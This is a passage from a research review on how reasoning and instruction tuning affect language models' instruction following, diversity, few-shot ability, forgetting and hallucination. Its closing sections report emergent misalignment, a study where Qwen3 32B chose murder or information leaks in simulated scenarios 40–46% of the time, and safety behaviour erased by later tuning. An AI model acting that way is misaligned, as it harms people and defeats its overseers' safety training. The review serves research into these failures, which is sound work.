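Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts so much text between the instruction and the answer that the model loses track of the instruction. Compliance fell as reasoning got longer, but harder problems also need longer reasoning, so difficulty may explain some of the fall. Qwen3-14B met all the constraints on 71% of the school problems but only 20% of the AIME problems.

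Two of their experiments changed the reasoning while keeping the problems the same. In one, they made a small model continue reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met. In the other, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, which raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its maths score from 70.0% to 63.8%. The distance explanation predicts this gain in compliance, but a reminder might help at any distance.

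Other evidence counts against distance as the main cause. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to think step by step before answering IFEval prompts. All but one did worse, and Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Yet the length of the reasoning barely correlated with how much it helped or hurt (between −0.18 and 0.15, depending on the model).

Li and colleagues propose that reasoning draws a model's attention away from the constraints. Each new token assigns attention weights to earlier ones, and the words of the constraint received less weight after reasoning. Some of that drop is automatic, because the weights add up to one and the reasoning text takes a share. But the drop was larger when reasoning had made the response worse, which fits their explanation.

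### The same model with reasoning on and off

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is different from training it to reason. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a built-in reasoning mode, scored 90.2% with the mode on and 90.6% with it off.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared nine models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights and prompts. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. It raised the scores of three of the four Tencent Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left the fourth unchanged. No single model's change was larger than sampling error.

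These averages are small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. Between 10% and 24% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Reasoning helped models meet constraints that require planning or counting across the whole response, but made them worse at constraints that one stray word or punctuation mark can break. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the choice of groups could have created the pattern, but it also appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

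In the Qwen3 models, reasoning lowered success on the exact-form constraints by 8.5 points. The drop was only about two points among pairs of answers of similar length, so longer answers probably caused much of it by giving the model more chances to break a constraint. Forgetting the rule doesn't seem to explain the failures on planning constraints, because when a response failed only with reasoning on, its reasoning tended to contain text highly relevant to the constraint.

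*SyntaxBench* (2026) reports a similar drop on tasks that require exact work on individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.90 with reasoning off and 0.82 with it on.

### Putting instructions back into the training

If instruction following weakens because training doesn't reward it, rewarding it should fix the problem without harming reasoning. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, tested this on models that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. They mixed maths and science questions with requests that had one to five constraints. Programs checked some constraints, and a small reward model scored those that need judgement, such as imitating an author's style.

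The seven-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. The model lost one to three points on the two AIME tests but gained elsewhere. It also improved from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench, whose constraints weren't in the training data.

In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without further training. They added an instruct model's weight changes to a reasoning model, after removing the part that would have disturbed its reasoning markers. On MathIF, the share of problems where the model met every constraint rose from 25.9% to 35.1%, and maths accuracy went from 53.8% to 54.8%. The IFEval score also rose, but that is weaker evidence because the team used IFEval prompts to decide how strongly to add each change.

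Reasoning models can also score highly on constraint tests. Grok 4.20 did so on IFBench, and Olmo 3's Think model did so on IFEval after reinforcement learning that included constraints.

IFEval scores fell by 12 to 23 points after further training for reasoning, whereas switching reasoning on in a finished model changed the score by less than four points either way. Reasoning itself is therefore not the main cause of the decline. Training that includes constraints can recover much of the loss, though neither repair method brought a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model quite up to the level of the ordinary instruct model.

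### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control a model's reasoning, for instance to read it in another language or check it with a program. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one instruction about the reasoning. The model had to reason in a particular language, stay under a word limit, write in JSON, use only capitals, avoid commas or end with a disclaimer.

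On average, the models followed instructions about their private reasoning 15.6% of the time. They complied 57.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the working in the visible response and applied the instruction there, so they could often meet these requirements. None of them reasoned in JSON or in capitals when told to. When DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words, it exceeded the limit by restating it, but it always reasoned in the requested language.

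Compliance was lower on datasets that were harder for the models, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. Each model's correlation is based on only five datasets, so its size is uncertain. Pointing out the failure and letting the model try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%.

Kwon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is responsible, because it rewards the answer and largely ignores how the model reaches it. They tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 238 of its own reasoning traces, rewritten to follow the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% but accuracy fell to 68%.

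### Correcting a few words at a time

A model trained to imitate a complete reasoning trace learns every incidental choice in it as well as the one that matters. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training only on corrections. Qwen3-32B starts reasoning, and an editor (a script or GPT-5) finds the first place where it breaks the instruction. The editor replaces as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens, and the model continues from there. If the model breaks the instruction again, the editor corrects it again, up to ten times.

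The usual SFT loss then applies only to the replacement text. A second term keeps the model's predictions for the uncorrected text close to those of the original model.

The table compares this method with the alternatives. "New prompts" pairs the same six kinds of instruction with different requests. "Unseen instructions" are three that no model was trained on: put a draft answer between tags, divide the reasoning into labelled sections, and compare two approaches before choosing one. The maths column shows accuracy on olympiad problems given without any instruction about the reasoning.

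| Training | ReasonIF | New prompts | Unseen instructions | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 21% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own edited traces in full | 40% | 57% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating complete GPT-5 traces | 92% | 97% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits collected once, before training | 87% | 97% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits collected throughout training | 97% | 95% | 34% | 59% |

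Imitating GPT-5 taught the model to follow instructions it hadn't seen, which we wouldn't expect if it were only memorising. The model also lost 18 points in maths, probably because GPT-5's way of reasoning replaced its own. Edits led to similar compliance, with a loss of two to four points.

The second and fifth rows use the same traces and differ mainly in which tokens count towards the loss. When every token counts, a correction of one or two tokens has little influence among the thousands the model would have written anyway.

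The model still scored 0% on JSON after reinforcement learning, because it never reasoned in JSON before training and so was never rewarded for it. An edit can introduce behaviour that the model would never have tried.

Transfer to unseen instructions depends heavily on the training setup. It fell from 68% to 30% without the term that keeps the model close to the original, while compliance on ReasonIF barely changed (87% to 85%). Collecting new edits throughout training gave the best ReasonIF score but halved the transfer, perhaps because later edits concentrated on the remaining mistakes in the six familiar categories.

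The researchers also used edits to teach the model to draft an answer in its reasoning, check it against the constraint and revise it. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of a kind included in training, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds it went from 93% to 91%, which is within the margin of error. Checking was the weak step, as the model noticed and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint, but 62% of those revisions worked. Teaching a model to use its reasoning this way can therefore improve compliance, but the benefit didn't extend to kinds of constraint not included in training.

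### Models that reason when told not to

Some models continue reasoning after a user switches it off. Qwen3 has a control token that switches reasoning off and leaves the private reasoning section empty. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on maths and science questions with reasoning off. A judge model found visible reasoning in 92% to 100% of the responses. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 4,062 tokens in this mode, compared with 1,729 for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

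The example prompt in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so some visible working is obedience. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", which mark a model reconsidering its work, are a better sign of unwanted reasoning. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used them 646 times with reasoning off and 83,703 times with it on, while Qwen2.5 never used them. The switch evidently suppresses most, but not all, of this behaviour.

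How well a model switches reasoning on and off depends on its training. Wang and colleagues tuned models on a mixture of examples with and without long reasoning. With 20,000 examples, responses to MATH500 with reasoning off averaged 2,214 tokens. When they taught reasoning first and then introduced the mixture, the average fell to 870.

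## What do models lose, or learn unintentionally, through instruction tuning?

Training a model to act as an assistant can make its answers less varied, weaken abilities it gained in pretraining, and change behaviour that the training examples didn't cover. These effects are in addition to the poorer answers that training on constraints can cause, and most are better documented than the claim that base models beat instruct models at maths. Many of the measurements cover all of post-training, not just instruction tuning.

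### Less varied answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths and stories. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of embeddings:

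$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses and $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$. A value near 0 means the responses all have nearly the same meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
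| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL applied directly to the base model | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused almost all of the Think model's loss of diversity. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% to 62%, but preference training then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two related reasoning models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model with more teachers.

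Switching off the Think model's reasoning lowered its accuracy without restoring diversity. Models trained with RL directly from the base model preserved diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the Think model.

The loss is easy to miss because the wording stays varied, or becomes more varied, while the meaning converges. In story writing, $D$ fell from 0.54 to about 0.20, yet a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads only one story sees the better quality but not that asking for 16 produces much the same story each time.

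Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval and 57% to 64% on maths, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

Less varied answers also make repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, although the Think model had only seven points left to gain. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, compared with seven for the other.

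### Weaker few-shot learning

Base models can pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt, and post-training sometimes weakens this ability. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, measured the effect by turning down the strength of post-training without retraining anything:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

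The weights $W_\lambda$ are those of the base model at $\lambda=0$ and the instruct model at $\lambda=1$. The researchers tried nine values of $\lambda$ on 18 models and tested each blend on 21 tasks with worked examples in the prompt. The table shows some of the average scores. The last column gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, from the instruct model to the best blend.

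| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | Best $\lambda$ | AlpacaEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

All 18 models did best at less than full strength. This alone is not decisive, because full strength was only one of nine options. If $\lambda$ made no difference and the best value were random, all 18 would still fall below full strength about 12% of the time. The size of the gains is better evidence. The best blends beat the instruct models by 0.4 to 5.3 points, though choosing $\lambda$ on the same tasks inflates these figures somewhat.

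The instruct model scored below its base model in only half of the 18 pairs, and higher in all five Llama pairs from version 3.1 onwards. Newer post-training seems to harm few-shot learning less, at least in the Llama family. The method can't show which stage of post-training is responsible for the difference.

The blend that is best at few-shot learning is usually a worse assistant than the instruct model, but a developer can choose a milder blend. At $\lambda=0.625$, Llama 3 70B scored 4.9% higher than the instruct model on the few-shot tasks, and its AlpacaEval win rate was no more than 1% lower, both in relative terms.

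### Filling gaps in code

Programmers may describe the code they want to a model, or have it fill a gap in a file as they type. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruct models tend to do worse at filling gaps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SAFIM, which removes a piece from the middle of a program, and on the completion version of BigCodeBench, where the model finishes a function from a written description.

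| Model | Filling gaps: base | Filling gaps: instruct | Completion: base | Completion: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

The instruct models often seem to keep generating code after they should stop. In samples of 50 failures on SAFIM, the base version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B added unnecessary code in 10% of cases and the instruct version in 58%. A programmer would still find these suggestions unusable, but adding unnecessary code is a different problem from losing the ability to code.

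Results on a second gap-filling test, based on HumanEval, are less reliable. The DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B instruct model scored 21 points below its base model, but in the same paper's problem-by-problem comparison, it solved more problems than the base model.

Chang and colleagues also isolated the effect of SFT by tuning the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B base model on growing portions of two public instruction datasets. Scores didn't change steadily across the 12 resulting checkpoints. On SAFIM, the base model scored 48.0%, and three successive late checkpoints scored 50.5%, 37.4% and 48.2%. SAFIM has 17,720 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain swings that large. Differences between training runs might, since they did only one run for each amount of data.

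SFT lowered the average score on three gap-filling tests by about 2% relative to the base model. Other abilities changed much more. Success at completing methods within a class rose from 35.9% to 59.3%, while the BigCodeBench completion score fell from 39.7% to 27.9%. Qwen's own instruct model, built on the same base model, scored 46.5% on BigCodeBench completion, above the base model, so whether instruction tuning causes this loss evidently depends on the training recipe.

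### Forgetting that averages hide

A model can lose knowledge during instruction tuning even if its average score stays the same. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after tuning may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. New facts about other subjects don't help someone who relied on one of the lost facts.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the two kinds of change separately for nearly 30 pairs of models. On multiple-choice tests, some answers change because the model was guessing, so they subtracted an estimate of this:

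$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

$F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, $a$ and $a'$ are the accuracies before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options. With four options, lucky guesses that didn't repeat would be expected to account for about 5 of the 15 answers the model in the example lost, which leaves about 10 points of forgetting.

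The released instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed low to moderate forgetting, where "moderate" means 10% to 20% of questions. They lost the most in culture and general knowledge and gained the most in maths. Larger models forgot less. Training base models on long reasoning caused similar forgetting but brought larger gains. Training an instruct model on a small amount of reasoning data caused little forgetting and brought little gain. With large amounts, the results varied, and models trained narrowly on code forgot the most.

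These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Some of the code models didn't answer with a letter when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside a program, and Harmon and colleagues point out that a wrong answer may only mean that the model no longer produces a fact it still stores. They also sampled answers at random, so a model with a steady 70% chance of answering a question correctly would go from right to wrong between two tests 21% of the time, even without any training. The correction for guessing doesn't account for this.

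Blending the weights of the earlier and later models, much as İrsoy and colleagues did, wasn't a reliable remedy. For two of the three models tested, even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance, severely in one case. The researchers suspect the two sets of weights had moved too far apart to blend well.

### Invented facts

When a training example contains a fact the model doesn't know, the model can reduce its loss only by raising the probability of an answer it has no basis for. Many researchers suspected that this teaches models to invent facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2 base model and simple questions, such as where a place is. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it across ten different prompts with worked examples, even when they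 sampled 16 extra answers per prompt.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. A simple formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Each unknown example therefore did slightly more harm than a known example did good.

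Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% if training stopped at the best point and 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned them all. Removing the unknown facts also worked. But training only on the facts the model knew best scored lower (40.5%) than training on facts it got right only sometimes (43.6%).

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models and looked for its cause. After learning 8,000 unknown facts, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost about 15 points on questions it had previously answered reliably. Without unknown facts in the training data, it lost almost nothing. The researchers then taught models facts about either invented names that resembled real ones or random codes. The invented names did more damage as their number grew,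 but even a million facts about codes did almost none.

The result suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones, because both kinds of fact should have been harmful if the model were simply learning to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work with a compatible finding, that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts the model had known, so a habit of guessing could still matter for questions it could never answer.

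They also tested two remedies on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca. Self-distillation penalises the model when its token probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in training. The other method updates only the attention layers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
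| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

On this realistic data, ordinary SFT lowered factual accuracy by only about 2.5 points, far less than in the artificial experiment. Self-distillation avoided the loss without making the model a worse assistant, but it requires running a second copy of the model during training. Freezing layers lowered the AlpacaEval score by about three points, and in the earlier experiment the model learned almost no new facts with frozen layers.

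Another remedy is to rewrite the examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke 3,468 human-written responses into separate claims, had the base model answer five questions about each claim, and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. If too little was left, they replaced the response with a refusal. They then tuned Qwen3 4B on the result and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

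| Training data | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Claims removed if the model gave them low probability | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims removed if the model couldn't recall them | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The last method cut false claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but the model refused half the requests and made about half as many correct claims. The paper's headline score rises from 34.1 to 76.4 partly because a refusal counts as a perfect answer. Filtering by probability removed only about a third of the false claims but kept nearly all the correct ones. Becker and colleagues found that the refusals almost always concerned people about whom the ordinary model had invented facts, so whether the stricter method is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do.

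### Lessons the examples didn't intend

The effects of tuning can also spread beyond the subject of the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Most experts surveyed beforehand hadn't expected this. Researchers have since reproduced it in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with ordinary SFT on every parameter.

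Changing how training proceeds doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules, which control how much the weights change at each step. None improved the model's behaviour elsewhere without making it learn the training examples less well. The test covered only one model and one subject, so other methods might still work.

These experiments usually start from an instruct model and use deliberately harmful data, so they don't show that ordinary instruction tuning makes models malicious. But data that looks harmless can also have side effects. When Ren and colleagues trained models on examples of worked reasoning, the models became better at reasoning but less safe.

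A much simpler experiment shows how hard it is to predict which trained habits will spread to other subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tuned Qwen3 4B on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10% of its answers on other subjects. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to about 95%, which makes sense because the statement presents the habit as a general rule. But adding a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes instead raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

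### Borrowed answers and lasting behaviour

Training on another model's responses can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the examples. De la Fuente and Conmy wanted to make Qwen3 32B, which had already been post-trained, less self-interested. They trained it on nearly 10,000 responses that Claude Opus had written from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. They measured ability with GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and misbehaviour with simulated situations where the model could commit murder or leak information.

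| Training data | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own responses based on the same philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses, then Qwen's answers to general requests | 71% | 41% |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's answers to general requests | 69% | 4% |

Mixing in about 3,000 of the model's own answers from the start prevented nearly all the damage and kept most of the improvement in behaviour, but it required about 30% more training examples and slightly increased misbehaviour. When Claude Sonnet answered the same general requests instead, GPQA accuracy was only 39%. This agrees with the evidence that SFT does less harm when its examples resemble what the model would write itself.

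The tuned model did worse partly because fewer of its responses reached a final answer. In one version of the experiment, about 71% of its responses to GPQA contained one, compared with 98% before training. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish. The training may not harm every ability. In related experiments on a smaller model, training on responses from a different model lowered GPQA scores but had no clear effect on MMLU.

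The fourth row of the table shows a second problem, which is that adding the model's own answers after the main training restored its ability but erased the new behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy also saw the new behaviour weaken when they tuned two finished models further on harmless general examples. At the worst point, the model trained only with SFT had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the one that had first gone through mid-training on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

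A company that tunes a released model for its own product could therefore accidentally remove the model's safety training. Ability tests might not reveal the loss, because GPQA scores rose while the behaviour was disappearing.
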